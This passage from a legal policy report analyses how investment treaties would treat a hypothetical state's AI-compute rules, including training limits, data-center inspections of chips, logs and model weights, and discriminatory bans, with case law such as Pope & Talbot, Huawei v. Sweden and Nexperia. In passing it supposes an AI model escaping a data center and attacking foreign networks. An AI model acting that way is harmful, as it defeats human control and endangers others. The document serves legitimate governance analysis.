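A specific promise could change the result, depending on what it covers. A *stabilization clause* is a promise, in a contract or law, that certain rules will stay the same for an investor for a fixed period, or that the state will make up for any change. The tribunal in *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007) said that without such a clause or a similar agreement, there is nothing objectionable about a state changing the law after an investment. The table gives rough estimates of how different promises would affect a claim over a training limit, assuming State C otherwise acts fairly.

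| What State C gave the owner | Claim over a training limit |
|---|---|
| A speech or national strategy welcoming AI investment | Very weak |
| Building and power permits | Weak, if the data center may continue other work |
| A ten-year agreement on tax rates | Weak, if State C keeps the rates |
| A letter confirming that the site may train models of any size | Strong |
| A contract freezing all rules on the data center's operation | Strongest |

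What a stability guarantee covers depends on its wording. Argentina's 2024 regime for large investments promises 30 years of stability in tax, customs and foreign exchange rules, and lets investors take disputes to international arbitration. It is open to technology projects, generally with a minimum investment of $200 million. A US data center owner in the scheme could challenge a new tax on computing power under both the scheme and the US–Argentina investment treaty. The stability guarantee would probably not cover a limit on AI training, because that is not a tax, customs or currency measure.

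A state may owe compensation for breaking a promise even if it had a good reason. In *Micula v. Romania* (2013), two Swedish brothers had built food factories in a poor region that offered ten years of tax incentives. Romania ended most of the incentives about four years early because it was joining the EU. The tribunal accepted that this was a rational policy, but a majority found that Romania had violated the investors' legitimate expectations. The tribunal awarded the investors about $250 million, including interest. If State C had promised the owner ten years without limits on training, strong evidence of danger might not be enough to defeat the owner's claim.

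Some treaties, including the US–Argentina treaty, also contain an *umbrella clause*, which obliges the state to keep its commitments to investors. Quinn Emanuel notes that breaking a contract can then support a separate treaty claim, depending on the clause's wording and on which public body signed the contract. An owner whose contract is with a city or a state-owned power company might not be able to use the clause.

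Permits usually give data center owners only limited assurances. A building permit lets the owner build, and a power permit lets it draw electricity, but neither covers what the computers may do. Withdrawing a permit is riskier for the state than restricting how the computers are used, as Peru found in *Bear Creek*. WilmerHale reports that a data center in Chile had its permits partially revoked over environmental concerns, which forced a major redesign. The firm expects disputes of this kind to become more common.

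A stabilization clause may not cover later additions to a project. Freeport-McMoRan, an American mining company, had a stability agreement with Peru for its Cerro Verde copper mine and later built a large new processing plant there. Peru charged royalties on the ore processed in the new plant, and in 2024 a tribunal majority rejected the company's claim, agreeing with Peru that the agreement covered only the original project. Data center owners replace their chips every few years and often add new halls, so they could easily end up in the same dispute with a host state.

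## Inspections and access to chips, logs and model weights

The inspection rule in the worked example costs the owner $60 million a year, which is far too little to count as expropriation. The owner could still have a claim if inspectors treated it badly or let its secrets leak, or if the rule broke one of the specific promises about technology that some treaties contain.

### What inspectors would look at

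Inspectors would probably start by counting the chips and checking serial numbers against purchase records. They would have to walk through the halls and open some racks, but the machines could keep running. If the owner's $6 billion of chips cost $40,000 each, it has 150,000 of them, and inspectors would not need to check every one. If 1 percent of the chips were doing something the owner had not declared, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of these about 95 percent of the time.

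Usage logs record which customer used which machines and for how long. They are easy to read, but they reveal who the customers are and roughly how large a model each is training.

Checking what a training run did is harder. Under Yonadav Shavit's fingerprinting scheme, inspectors would also repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the developer's records are genuine. This uses chip time and exposes some of the developer's methods.

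Code and weights are the most sensitive, for different reasons. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. No inspector could memorize them, so the state can limit the risk by making sure no copy leaves the building. But a clever technique in the training code may be only a few lines long. An inspector could remember it and take it to a future employer, and searching bags at the door would not prevent that.

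| Step | Main cost | What it exposes | Whose secret it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Staff to escort inspectors | Size and layout of the data center | Owner's |
| Reading usage logs | Staff time | Customers, and the size and timing of their work | Owner's and customers' |
| Checking a training run | Some chip time | Training methods and data | Developer's |
| Examining code or weights | A secure room and supervision | The model itself | Developer's |

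Stopping the machines would be much more expensive than any of these steps. The data center earns about $8.2 million a day, so a one-week halt would cost nearly as much as a year of ordinary inspections.

The owner usually has little direct stake in the most valuable secrets, because they belong to its tenants. If a model leaked, the developer would suffer most of the loss. The owner might lose customers who no longer trusted the site, but it would have to prove that this was why they left.

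### Pope & Talbot v. Canada

The closest precedent for a badly run inspection is a timber dispute between Canada and Pope & Talbot, an American company that owned three sawmills in British Columbia. In 1996 Canada agreed to restrain lumber exports to the United States and gave producers quotas that they could export without a fee or at a reduced one. Pope & Talbot was unhappy with its quota and claimed $500 million under NAFTA, according to the Government of Canada. In 2000 the tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because the quota system had not interfered substantially with the company's use of its property. It later upheld the company's complaint about an audit but rejected almost everything else.

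The company notified Canada of its claim on December 24, 1998. The Softwood Lumber Division officials who ran the quota system then went back to the company's file. The company had reported selling more lumber in 1994 and 1995 than it produced. The division had already asked about this by telephone and accepted the company's explanation that it had run down its inventory. In January 1999 the division asked again in writing and got the same answer.

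In April the division announced a "verification review". The company invited the inspectors to its head office in Portland, Oregon, where it kept the records. The division insisted that the company bring the records to Canada, although they would fill several trucks, and also asked for bank statements and accountants' working papers. It gave no reason for refusing to go to Portland. At the hearing, the head of the division could not point to any rule against inspecting records abroad, and his predecessor knew of no legal obstacle.

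Officials warned the company that it might receive no more quota if it did not comply. When its lawyer asked what authority they had for the review, they replied that the government was acting lawfully. That same day they told their minister that neither the statute nor its regulations specifically authorized such reviews, and that the Department of Justice was still preparing an opinion. They also told him the company was refusing to cooperate and hinted that it might have committed a crime. The tribunal found that the company had cooperated and that the hint was wholly unjustified.

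The inspectors finally examined the records in Vancouver in July and confirmed the company's original explanation, but the division did not tell the minister. After 12 weeks of silence, the division wrote to the company about "systemic errors" and demanded a new questionnaire. When the company asked for the inspectors' report, the division offered to explain by telephone, but it told the minister that sharing the details would defeat the purpose of the review.

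As far as the tribunal knew, Canada never cut the company's quota because of the review. The tribunal still called the relationship that year "more like combat than cooperative regulation" and found in April 2001 that Canada had denied the company fair treatment. In July 2001 the three NAFTA governments declared that the treaty required only the customary minimum standard of treatment. The tribunal ruled in 2002 that the officials' conduct violated even Canada's narrow reading of that standard, and that it should "shock and outrage every reasonable citizen of Canada".

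The tribunal awarded the company a small fraction of its claim. The award was $407,646, nearly all of it for lawyers and accountants, or $461,566 with interest. The tribunal also ordered Canada to pay $120,200 in arbitration costs. The company got nothing for its managers' time, because it would have paid their salaries anyway. It also got nothing for a week when its mills were idle, because it had enough lumber in stock to fill every order.

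A compute owner with a similar complaint might not recover much either, since under this reasoning the salaries of engineers who escort inspectors are a fixed cost. But a data center has no inventory to sell while its machines are stopped. If inspectors stopped them for a week without a good reason, the owner would lose about $58 million in cash flow and could not make it up later.

Canada could probably have won the case if its officials had first confirmed their legal authority, then gone to Portland and shown the company what they found. The case is therefore not a reason for governments to avoid checking what companies tell them. The tribunal declined to guess at the officials' motives, but a regulator that opens an inspection just after a company files a claim should expect a tribunal to look closely at the timing.

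### When the state discloses what it collected

Even when inspectors behave well, a company can also suffer serious harm if the government later releases the information they collected. This was the main issue in *Einarsson v. Canada*, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog. Three American citizens, a father and his two sons, own Geophysical Service Incorporated (GSI), a Canadian company that surveyed the seabed and licensed its data to oil and gas companies. Canadian regulators collected the data and eventually released it to other companies. GSI sued in Canada and lost. The courts accepted that GSI held copyright in the data but ruled that offshore oil and gas laws allowed the disclosure.

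The family is claiming $534.4 million under NAFTA, according to the Government of Canada. In its written argument, excerpted in OGEL's *Theodore D. Einarsson and others v Canada ICSID Case No. UNCT/20/6* (2022), the family says the court decisions confiscated GSI's copyright and destroyed its business. It also says they enforced a requirement to transfer proprietary knowledge to third parties, which NAFTA prohibited.

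Canada's main reply is that GSI "understood the rules of the game". The Government of Canada's *Counter-Memorial on Jurisdiction, Merits and Damages* (2023) explains that companies that wanted to survey the seabed had to give regulators their reports and maps, which the regulators could publish after a confidentiality period. Since 1982, the legal minimum for that period had been five years. For a time, regulators extended it to 10 years off the Atlantic coast and 15 in the far north, so that companies had longer to sell licenses. Canada adds that the family bought its original data library for only $450,000 in 1993, when many of the reports were already public, and blames GSI's collapse on the company's own business failures. It also argues that the claim is too late, because the family knew about the rules long before the three-year deadline for bringing a NAFTA claim.

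The case is still pending, and no award is public.

If Canada wins because the rules were clear from the start, State C would have a good reason to publish its confidentiality rules before anyone builds a data center. But Canada released seismic data to encourage oil exploration, after giving companies years to profit from it. State C would have no similar reason to release a tenant's model weights or an owner's customer list. If it promised secrecy and then passed usage logs to a domestic cloud company, its position would be much weaker than Canada's.

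### If thieves take the weights

A state might face a claim even if a leak is accidental. Suppose State C's inspectors copy a model's weights to a government server for testing, and hackers steal them. The owner or developer might then rely on the promise of *full protection and security*, which requires the state to take reasonable care to protect an investment but does not guarantee it against all harm. In *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* (1990), a shrimp farm partly owned by a Hong Kong company was destroyed during fighting between security forces and rebels. The tribunal could not establish who had destroyed the farm, but it held Sri Lanka liable because the government could have taken precautions beforehand, such as asking the company to remove staff the government suspected of helping the rebels.

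Tribunals disagree about whether a state's duty to protect foreign investments extends beyond physical harm. Lightfoot and colleagues think a state could breach it if the state fails to take reasonable measures against a cyberattack on a technology company, or if its own agents take part in one. Some treaties make this argument difficult. The Korea–US agreement, for instance, defines the duty as providing the level of police protection that customary international law requires. No known award deals with a stolen AI model.

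A theft from an inspector's server would still give the investor a stronger claim than an ordinary hack. State C would have chosen to make the copy and how to store it, so a tribunal could ask whether the state encrypted the file, limited who could open it and deleted it after the tests. If the owner could not rely on the protection and security clause, it could argue that failing to take these precautions was unfair treatment. The developer has more to complain about than the owner, but it may have no protected investment in State C if it only rents computing time from abroad.

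### Forced technology transfer and local spending

*Performance requirements* are conditions such as handing over technology or buying local goods. Most bilateral treaties do not ban them, according to Lightfoot and colleagues, but where a ban exists, it can be easier to use than the other protections because an investor does not have to show that it lost most of its investment or that officials acted unfairly.

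In *Mobil and Murphy v. Canada*, two American oil companies with stakes in oil fields off Newfoundland challenged guidelines that the regional petroleum board issued in 2004. The guidelines required operators to spend a share of their revenue on research, education and training in the province, and the companies argued that this forced them to buy local services they did not need. In 2012 the tribunal rejected their claim of unfair treatment, but a majority agreed that the guidelines were a banned performance requirement. The companies received about 17 million Canadian dollars in 2015, and Canada paid Mobil another 35 million in 2020 to settle a second claim over later spending.

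State C could make the same mistake with an inspection rule. If it required the owner to hire auditors from local firms, or to install monitoring equipment made in State C, the rule could be a performance requirement even if the inspections were reasonable. State C would be safer setting technical standards and letting the owner choose any supplier that meets them.

The ban on forced technology transfer is harder to apply to inspections. The Korea–US agreement prohibits requiring a transfer of technology or proprietary knowledge to a "person" in the host state, defined as an individual or an enterprise. A regulator is arguably neither, and looking at a model in a locked room is arguably not a transfer. An order to give a copy to a state-owned AI company would much more clearly breach the ban. Lightfoot and colleagues point out that a state might not avoid the ban by calling a demand for access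 to AI models a cybersecurity measure.

*Einarsson* may clarify some of this. Canada argues that releasing seismic data was not a "transfer" to a person in Canada. It also argues that NAFTA let a state require disclosure in exchange for an advantage. If the tribunal accepts the second argument, State C could reduce its risk under similarly worded treaties by attaching inspection terms to an optional tax break. Attaching them to the basic operating permit would be riskier, because the owner could argue that permission to do business is not an advantage.

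The Korea–US agreement also has exceptions to the technology transfer ban for some disclosures that comply with the World Trade Organization's rules on trade secrets, and for measures necessary to protect human life or health. An inspection rule for dangerous AI systems should have a good chance of qualifying, as long as the state does not apply it arbitrarily or use it as disguised protectionism. Investors can arbitrate a breach of the ban under this agreement. A US data center owner in Mexico normally cannot, because the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement contains a similar ban but leaves it out of the short list of breaches that investors can arbitrate.

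### Source-code clauses

Some trade agreements restrict government access to source code, the instructions that programmers write. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement prohibits a government from demanding the source code of another member's software, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower clause that covers mass-market software but not software used for critical infrastructure.

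The North American clause has an explicit exception that lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. This exception fits well when officials inspect a data center because they suspect an undeclared training run. It might not cover a rule that made every developer file its code with the government in advance, because no specific inspection would be under way. The CPTPP clause has no comparable exception, so a government would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions or argue that the clause does not cover the software.

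It is unclear whether these clauses protect model weights. Programmers write the training code, but a computer produces the weights by adjusting billions of numbers, so the weights are not source code in the usual sense. A developer could argue that they express an algorithm, but the North American clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code. The clauses do not cover chip counts or most usage logs.

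Investors generally cannot enforce source-code clauses themselves, because the clauses are in chapters on digital trade and ISDS covers breaches of the investment chapter. A company has to persuade its home government to bring a case against the host state. It could try to argue that the breach is unfair treatment, but the Canadian judge who reviewed *Metalclad* rejected a similar attempt to rely on a duty of transparency from another part of NAFTA. Many US agreements now state that breaching one provision does not by itself breach the FET clause.

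This separation may not last. A recent investment treaty between Canada and the United Arab Emirates allows investor claims and defines "algorithm" in almost the same words as the North American agreement. However, the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization talks in 2023, partly to keep more freedom to regulate technology companies.

### Lessons from chemical and nuclear inspections

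Governments already let international inspectors into factories and power plants that contain valuable secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may visit private chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons. They must collect only the information they need, and each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that remains in force for five years after they leave the job.

The treaty also provides for *managed access* when one state demands a special inspection of a site in another. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove confidential papers. It can also ask that a chemical analysis show only whether listed chemicals are present, so that the results do not reveal the plant's other products. Compute inspections could work similarly, using software that shows inspectors whether a training run exceeded the legal limit without revealing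 the code or the customer's name.

Nuclear inspections are a useful precedent for inspecting model weights. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can return to examine it. A later protocol lets states arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets. State C could likewise leave the weights at the data center and let inspectors run their tests there on a machine with no outside connection.

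A company whose secrets leak has weak remedies under these systems. The chemical weapons treaty sets up a commission to settle confidentiality disputes that involve states, but not other disputes, and the inspecting organization is not liable for breaches by its staff. An investment treaty could give a foreign owner a more direct claim if State C's own officials leaked the information. If international inspectors leaked it, the owner would have to show that State C was responsible for them or had failed to take reasonable precautions.

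Mistakes in AI inspections can also do more harm than mistakes in chemical plant inspections, because anyone with enough chips can run stolen model weights, while a stolen chemical formula is useful only to someone with a suitable factory. AI data centers therefore need confidentiality rules at least as strict as those written for chemical plants.

### Designing the inspection rule in the worked example

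State C can write its rule in very different ways, even if each version costs the owner about $60 million a year. The table sorts the main options by legal risk.

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A statute lists the inspectors' powers | Officials cannot identify their powers |
| Which sites | All data centers above a certain size | Only foreign-owned ones |
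| Chip checks | A random sample while machines run | A halt of the whole site |
| Usage logs | Coded customer names and limited access | Publication, or sharing with competitors |
| Code and weights | Tests in a secure room on site | Copies on government servers |
| Auditors and equipment | Any supplier that meets the standard | Local suppliers only |
| Results | The owner sees them and can respond | Penalties for errors that officials will not explain |

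Surprise inspections are not necessarily high risk. State C has a good reason to give little notice, because an owner with weeks of warning could move chips or delete logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows special inspections with as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. State C could give similarly short notice if its law provided for this in advance and the owner could still protect unrelated secrets during the visit.

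## Rules that fall harder on foreign owners: telecom and chip disputes

State C could write careful inspection rules and still lose a case if it applied them only to foreign-owned data centers. Most investment treaties prohibit discrimination. To prove it, an owner has to show that the state treated a comparable investor better without a good reason, even if the owner's loss was not severe and the state broke no promise.

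The owner can compare its treatment with that of local investors (national treatment) or investors from a third country (most-favored-nation, or MFN, treatment), but generally only if it and those investors are "in like circumstances". If State C closed an American data center but let a similar French one keep running, the American owner could rely on MFN treatment even if no local company had a data center. Lightfoot and colleagues note that these duties cover both rules that mention nationality and rules that look neutral but burden foreigners more in practice.

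Treaties often contain exceptions. The non-discrimination duties in the Korea–US agreement, for example, do not apply to subsidies or government procurement, so Korea could limit data center subsidies to Korean owners.

### S.D. Myers v. Canada

S.D. Myers, the Ohio company that wanted to treat Canadian PCB waste, won its case mainly because of discrimination. The company charged less than its main Canadian competitor, in northern Alberta, and its plant was much closer to most of the waste. In October 1995 the US government gave it permission to import the waste. Within a month, Canada's environment minister banned exports, saying the ban protected health and the environment.

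The tribunal concluded in 2000 that Canada had mainly wanted to protect its disposal industry from American competition. The minister had told Parliament that Canadians should handle PCBs in Canada, and government documents showed that officials were concerned about the industry. The tribunal treated Myers and the Canadian companies as comparable because they were competing for the same customers.

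The tribunal accepted that Canada had a legitimate interest in keeping its own disposal industry, so that it would not depend on another country to take its waste. But it thought Canada could have done this with subsidies or government contracts instead of closing the border. It later awarded Myers about 6 million Canadian dollars plus interest.

The tribunal also said that a protectionist motive is not enough, because the measure must actually put the foreign investor at a disadvantage. So if State C's training limit applied equally to a local cloud company, one email from a minister who wants to help that company would not make the limit discriminatory. The email would be much more damaging to State C's defense if the local company were exempt.

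### Who is comparable to the owner?

Tribunals have chosen very different comparators. In *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2004), an earlier dispute between the same parties over tax refunds, the tribunal compared an oil exporter with exporters of flowers and seafood. The *Methanex* tribunal looked for the closest match. Methanex wanted to be compared with American ethanol producers, which stood to gain from California's ban on MTBE, but the tribunal chose American methanol producers, which the ban hurt just as much as Methanex.

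The owner of the only frontier-scale data center in State C has no close match, so a tribunal might reject its discrimination claim for lack of a comparator. But it could instead look for the next best comparator, as the tribunal did in *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007). Mexico had put a 20 percent tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax did not mention nationality, but American companies owned most of the plants that made corn syrup, while the cane sugar industry was largely Mexican. The tribunal compared the two groups because they sold sweetener to the same bottlers, and it awarded the American investors $33.5 million.

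On this reasoning, the owner could compare itself with a local company that rents out far fewer chips, as long as the two compete for some of the same customers. State C would reply that the owner's data center is dangerous because of its size. If that is true, it is a good answer, because the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot* held that a state may treat competitors differently if the difference is reasonably connected to a rational policy that does not itself favor local companies.

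#### A threshold that catches only foreign firms

The owner in the worked example has about 150,000 chips. If the largest local data center has 20,000 and State C bans large training runs at any site with more than 25,000, the ban affects only the foreign owner.

That alone should not make it discriminatory. Foreign companies own the largest data centers in many countries, so almost any rule about very large sites there would apply mainly to foreigners. State C would still have to explain why it chose 25,000 chips, and a threshold just above the size of the leading local company would look suspicious.

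A limit on the number of chips is also a rather poor way to prevent a large training run. A run that takes three months on the owner's 150,000 chips would take almost two years on the local company's 20,000, assuming the chips are equally good and work together equally well. The local company could therefore legally train the same model. State C might argue that nobody would wait that long, or that a slower run gives regulators time to intervene. But a limit on the total computation in a run would address the danger more directly and apply to both companies.

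The EU AI Act bases its threshold on total computation. The threshold covers mostly American developers, but it probably covers France's Mistral too, which makes it harder to call protectionist.

State C's later actions could matter even more. If the local company grew to 30,000 chips and the government then raised the threshold to 40,000, the foreign owner would have a much stronger claim. An exemption for a national AI laboratory could also strengthen the claim, unless the laboratory operated in a truly different way, such as training under constant government supervision.

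### Huawei v. Sweden

Huawei's claim against Sweden is the most important pending case about a technology rule that names foreign companies. In October 2020 Sweden's telecom regulator approved four operators for an auction of 5G frequencies, on the condition that they not install products from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese company, in the central functions of their new networks. Operators that used existing infrastructure for those functions had to remove the two companies' products from it by January 1, 2025.

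In Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022), the company claims that Sweden breached its 1982 treaty with China in three ways:

- **Discrimination.** The ban favored Ericsson, a Swedish company that competes with Huawei around the world.
- **Unfair treatment.** The ban was arbitrary, disproportionate and contrary to Huawei's expectations, and the company had no chance to defend itself.
- **Expropriation.** The ban had the effect of taking Huawei's investments without compensation.

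The treaty between Sweden and China does not promise national treatment. Huawei relies on that treaty's most-favored-nation (MFN) clause to borrow the promise from Sweden's 1994 treaty with Hong Kong. Tribunals have generally accepted this kind of borrowing more readily than attempts to import another treaty's arbitration clause, although some have refused it.

Ericsson is an obvious comparator because it sells the same kind of equipment to the same operators. But two of the operators also chose Nokia, a Finnish company, so Sweden was not simply reserving the market for a local company. Nokia could still help Huawei's case as a comparator under the most-favored-nation (MFN) clause.

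The central question is whether a supplier's home country can make it different from its competitors. The Swedish security agencies were concerned about the Chinese government's influence over Chinese companies. Huawei replies that it had no security incident in Sweden in 20 years, and that the regulator identified no specific threat. A tribunal could accept both points and still think Sweden had a reason to act before anything went wrong.

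Sweden may have more trouble defending its process. In May 2020 the regulator said the Security Police and the armed forces had not excluded any supplier. One operator says it asked the two agencies again on September 3 and heard that nothing had changed. On September 30 the agencies recommended excluding Huawei. The operators had four days to comment on the reports, but Huawei had no chance to comment. Huawei challenged the ban in the Swedish courts and lost, most recently on appeal in 2022.

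Huawei estimated that it would lose 5.2 billion kronor (about €520 million) in revenue from 2021 to 2025. Its lost profit over those years should be smaller. However, the operators' licenses run until the end of 2045, and Huawei said it would calculate its full claim later.

#### Sweden's objections and the hearing

Sweden argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023), Sweden said the treaty did not protect Huawei's Swedish subsidiary because Huawei owned it through a Dutch company. Sweden also said that Huawei had no right to supply 5G networks, and that the Chinese government had not authorized Huawei to invest in 5G in Sweden.

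Sweden wanted a separate ruling on these objections before the main case, but the tribunal refused. The arbitrators said the treaty's text did not appear to exclude indirect ownership. They also thought the question of Huawei's 5G rights overlapped too much with the rest of the dispute, which included 3G, 4G and fixed-line equipment. They did not finally reject either objection.

A compute owner could face the same argument about future business. Its contracts might cover its current chips but not the next generation, or the site but not the right to run ever larger training jobs. An owner that had already signed contracts for the restricted work would be in a better position than one that only hoped to win them.

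The tribunal held its hearing in London from November 25 to December 5, 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) then allowed each side up to 135,000 words of further argument and set June 2025 deadlines for filings on costs. The case was still pending in mid-2026, and no award appears to be public.

### The EU's plan to exclude high-risk suppliers

More disputes like the one with Sweden could follow. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate countries as cybersecurity concerns. Companies based in or controlled from those countries would become "high-risk suppliers". Telecom operators would have to stop using their products in key equipment, and the companies would lose access to EU funding and some public contracts. The Commission wanted mobile operators to replace the products within 36 months, but governments asked for more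 flexibility, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*.

In his legal opinion *European Legislation and Obligations under Public International Law*, Christoph Schreuer (2026) argues that this could expose member states to treaty claims. Schreuer is a prominent scholar of investment law, but he wrote the opinion at the request of Gaillard Banifatemi Shelbaya Disputes, one of the two law firms that filed Huawei's case against Sweden. He describes the opinion as independent.

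He mainly argues that a state cannot excuse a breach of one treaty by pointing to its own law or to an agreement with other states. China is not an EU member, so an EU regulation cannot reduce the rights that a member state promised to Chinese investors. If the regulation conflicts with the treaty, the member state remains bound by both and may have to exclude a Chinese supplier under EU law, then compensate that supplier under the treaty.

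Every EU country except Ireland has an investment treaty with China. All of these treaties promise most-favored-nation treatment, but only 15 of the 26 countries also promised national treatment, according to Schreuer's list. Only Finland's treaty has a clause that preserves the state's power to protect its essential security interests, so Sweden has to defend its ban without one. Ending the treaties would not help much, because most would protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years, as EU Reporter's *EU Cybersecurity Act could expose member states to costly investment treaty claims* explains.

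#### The contrary view

The Commission considers such exclusions lawful. In 2023 it said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers and that member states' restrictions on them were justified. It also concluded that Sweden's ban complied with EU law and applied to take part in the arbitration.

ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024) let the Commission file 20 pages on the EU's security rules for 5G, but not on how much freedom EU law gives member states to protect their security. The tribunal reasoned that how far it should defer to Sweden was a question of international law, including the treaty. This reasoning supports Schreuer's view that compliance with EU law is not a complete defense, but it does not mean that Sweden broke the treaty.

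Schreuer's conclusion also holds only if there is a conflict. A member state could argue that a supplier influenced by a foreign government is not in like circumstances with one that is not, or that the police powers doctrine covers the exclusion. Some Chinese investors might be unable to bring a discrimination claim, because several of China's older treaties allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation for expropriation.

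In a separate opinion requested by the law firm VVGB Advocaten, Geraldo Vidigal argues that the exclusions would break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, according to MLex's *Banning EU cyber suppliers would breach WTO rules, legal opinion says* (2026). This risk differs from an investment treaty claim because only governments can bring WTO cases, and a government found in breach must usually change the rule or face trade retaliation, rather than compensate the supplier.

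EU governments have since dropped the plan to designate whole countries, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. They reportedly feared economic retaliation from Beijing. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures in April if the EU discriminated against Chinese companies, according to Yicai Global's *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*. Regulators could still ban or remove equipment from individual companies.

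The change makes it harder to argue that the law itself discriminates by nationality. But a ban on one named company would still look a lot like Sweden's, and the company would ask why regulators chose it and not a competitor. Buyers of banned equipment may also have claims. The Danish operator TDC NET, for example, won compensation for removing Huawei products. If State C banned a certain country's AI chips, the owner of a data center full of them could lose far more than the company that had already sold them.

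### Nexperia and the Dutch emergency order

A state might want to take control of decisions at a data center without closing it, for example to stop the owner from moving chips or model weights abroad. The Netherlands did something similar at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law, meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency, to issue an order letting him block or reverse certain decisions at Nexperia. Normal production could continue. The government said it was responding to serious management failures and the risk that important technology would leave Europe, and denied acting because of the owner's Chinese nationality. In a separate case brought by Nexperia's managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive,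 who was also Wingtech's founder, and put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under temporary management.

China then restricted exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The minister suspended his order on November 19, but the court's measures remained in place.

Wingtech threatened to bring a claim, reportedly for as much as $8 billion, under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. It is unclear whether the company has filed one. The treaty is a fairly strong basis for a claim because, according to Schreuer, it promises fair treatment, national treatment and MFN treatment, and has no security exception.

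Wingtech would still have difficulty finding a comparator. It would need to show that the government would have left a Dutch or American owner alone after similar conduct. It would also have to separate the loss that the minister's order caused in seven weeks from the loss caused by the court's measures. A state is also responsible for its courts, but a company usually has to show a serious denial of justice to win a claim over a court ruling.

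Nexperia is also suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain in*). This is an ordinary commercial lawsuit, and its result would not decide whether the Netherlands broke the treaty.

### Coupang and a Mexico City taxi app

A government's response to an accident can also lead to a discrimination claim. In November 2025 the online retailer Coupang, an American company that does most of its business in South Korea, disclosed that someone had accessed data from about 33.7 million customer accounts. Several Korean agencies began investigating, and politicians called for severe penalties.

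In January 2026 Greenoaks and Altimeter, two American investment firms with shares in Coupang, notified Korea that they intended to bring a claim under the Korea–US agreement. They alleged that the government was using the breach to attack an American company and help its competitors. Korea denied this and said it was enforcing its laws. The agreement requires at least 90 days' notice, so the firms could have filed for arbitration from late April. It is unclear whether they did.

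The best companies to compare with Coupang may be Korean ones that lost customer data, even in other industries. SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, had a breach in 2025 that affected about 23 million subscribers, and the privacy regulator fined it roughly 135 billion won ($97 million). A larger fine for Coupang would not by itself prove discrimination, because its breach involved more accounts and regulators could also consider how well each company had protected the data and how quickly it reported the breach. The two sides also disagree about how serious Coupang's breach was, since the company says the culprit kept data from only about 3,000 accounts.

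The same comparison could matter after an AI accident. If a model escaped from a local company's data center and State C only fined the company, State C would need a good reason to close a foreign-owned data center after a similar escape. It could more easily defend closing both for a week while investigators worked out what happened.

In May 2026 ICSID published an award rejecting a NAFTA claim by American and Canadian investors in L1bre, a company that was to provide a digital taxi-hailing and payment system for Mexico City until the city abruptly canceled the contract. According to Mealey's *Split Tribunal Rejects Taxicab App Developers' Claims Against Mexico* (2026), one arbitrator dissented and called the cancellation political. A canceled city contract is quite different from a general safety rule, but the case suggests that even investors with a contract and some evidence of political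 motives can have trouble persuading a majority of the tribunal.

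## Security exceptions, general exceptions and necessity

The police powers doctrine is mainly a defense against expropriation claims, but an exception in the treaty can also defeat claims of unfair treatment and discrimination. Many treaties have an exception for security, and some have another for health and the environment. If a treaty has neither, the state can plead necessity under customary international law, but this defense rarely succeeds.

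### Who decides what security requires

A *self-judging* security exception covers measures the state itself "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Other clauses cover measures that are "necessary", and the tribunal decides whether they were. The International Court of Justice relied on this difference in 1986, when the United States defended its trade embargo on Nicaragua. The treaty between the two countries did not contain the word "considers", so the Court judged the matter itself and was not persuaded that the embargo was necessary.

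The clause in the Korea–US agreement is about as strong as a security exception can be. It is self-judging, and a footnote requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies once a state invokes it. If Korea closed an American data center and invoked the clause, the owner's claim would almost certainly fail, however weak the evidence of danger. The United States could do the same to a Korean owner in Texas. Its agreement with Singapore also has a self-judging clause, though without the footnote. Korean and Singaporean owners' treaty claims over a US ban on superintelligence may therefore be worth little.

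Without such a footnote, a tribunal can probably still ask whether the state acted in good faith. Some self-judging clauses also apply only in certain situations. The clause in the Canada–China treaty, for example, covers arms trading, nuclear non-proliferation, and war or another "emergency in international relations". In June 2025 Canada ordered Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, to cease operations because Chinese law could oblige the company to help China's security agencies. Hikvision has threatened a claim under the treaty, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*.

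WTO rules use the same phrase. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and found one between Russia and Ukraine. An accident at one data center might not qualify unless it affected relations with another country, for example if the escaped model attacked foreign networks.

### One canceled satellite contract, two rulings

Two tribunals considered the same Indian decision under different security clauses. In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease most of the capacity of two satellites to Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders. Devas planned to offer broadband and video services using 70 MHz of S-band radio spectrum.

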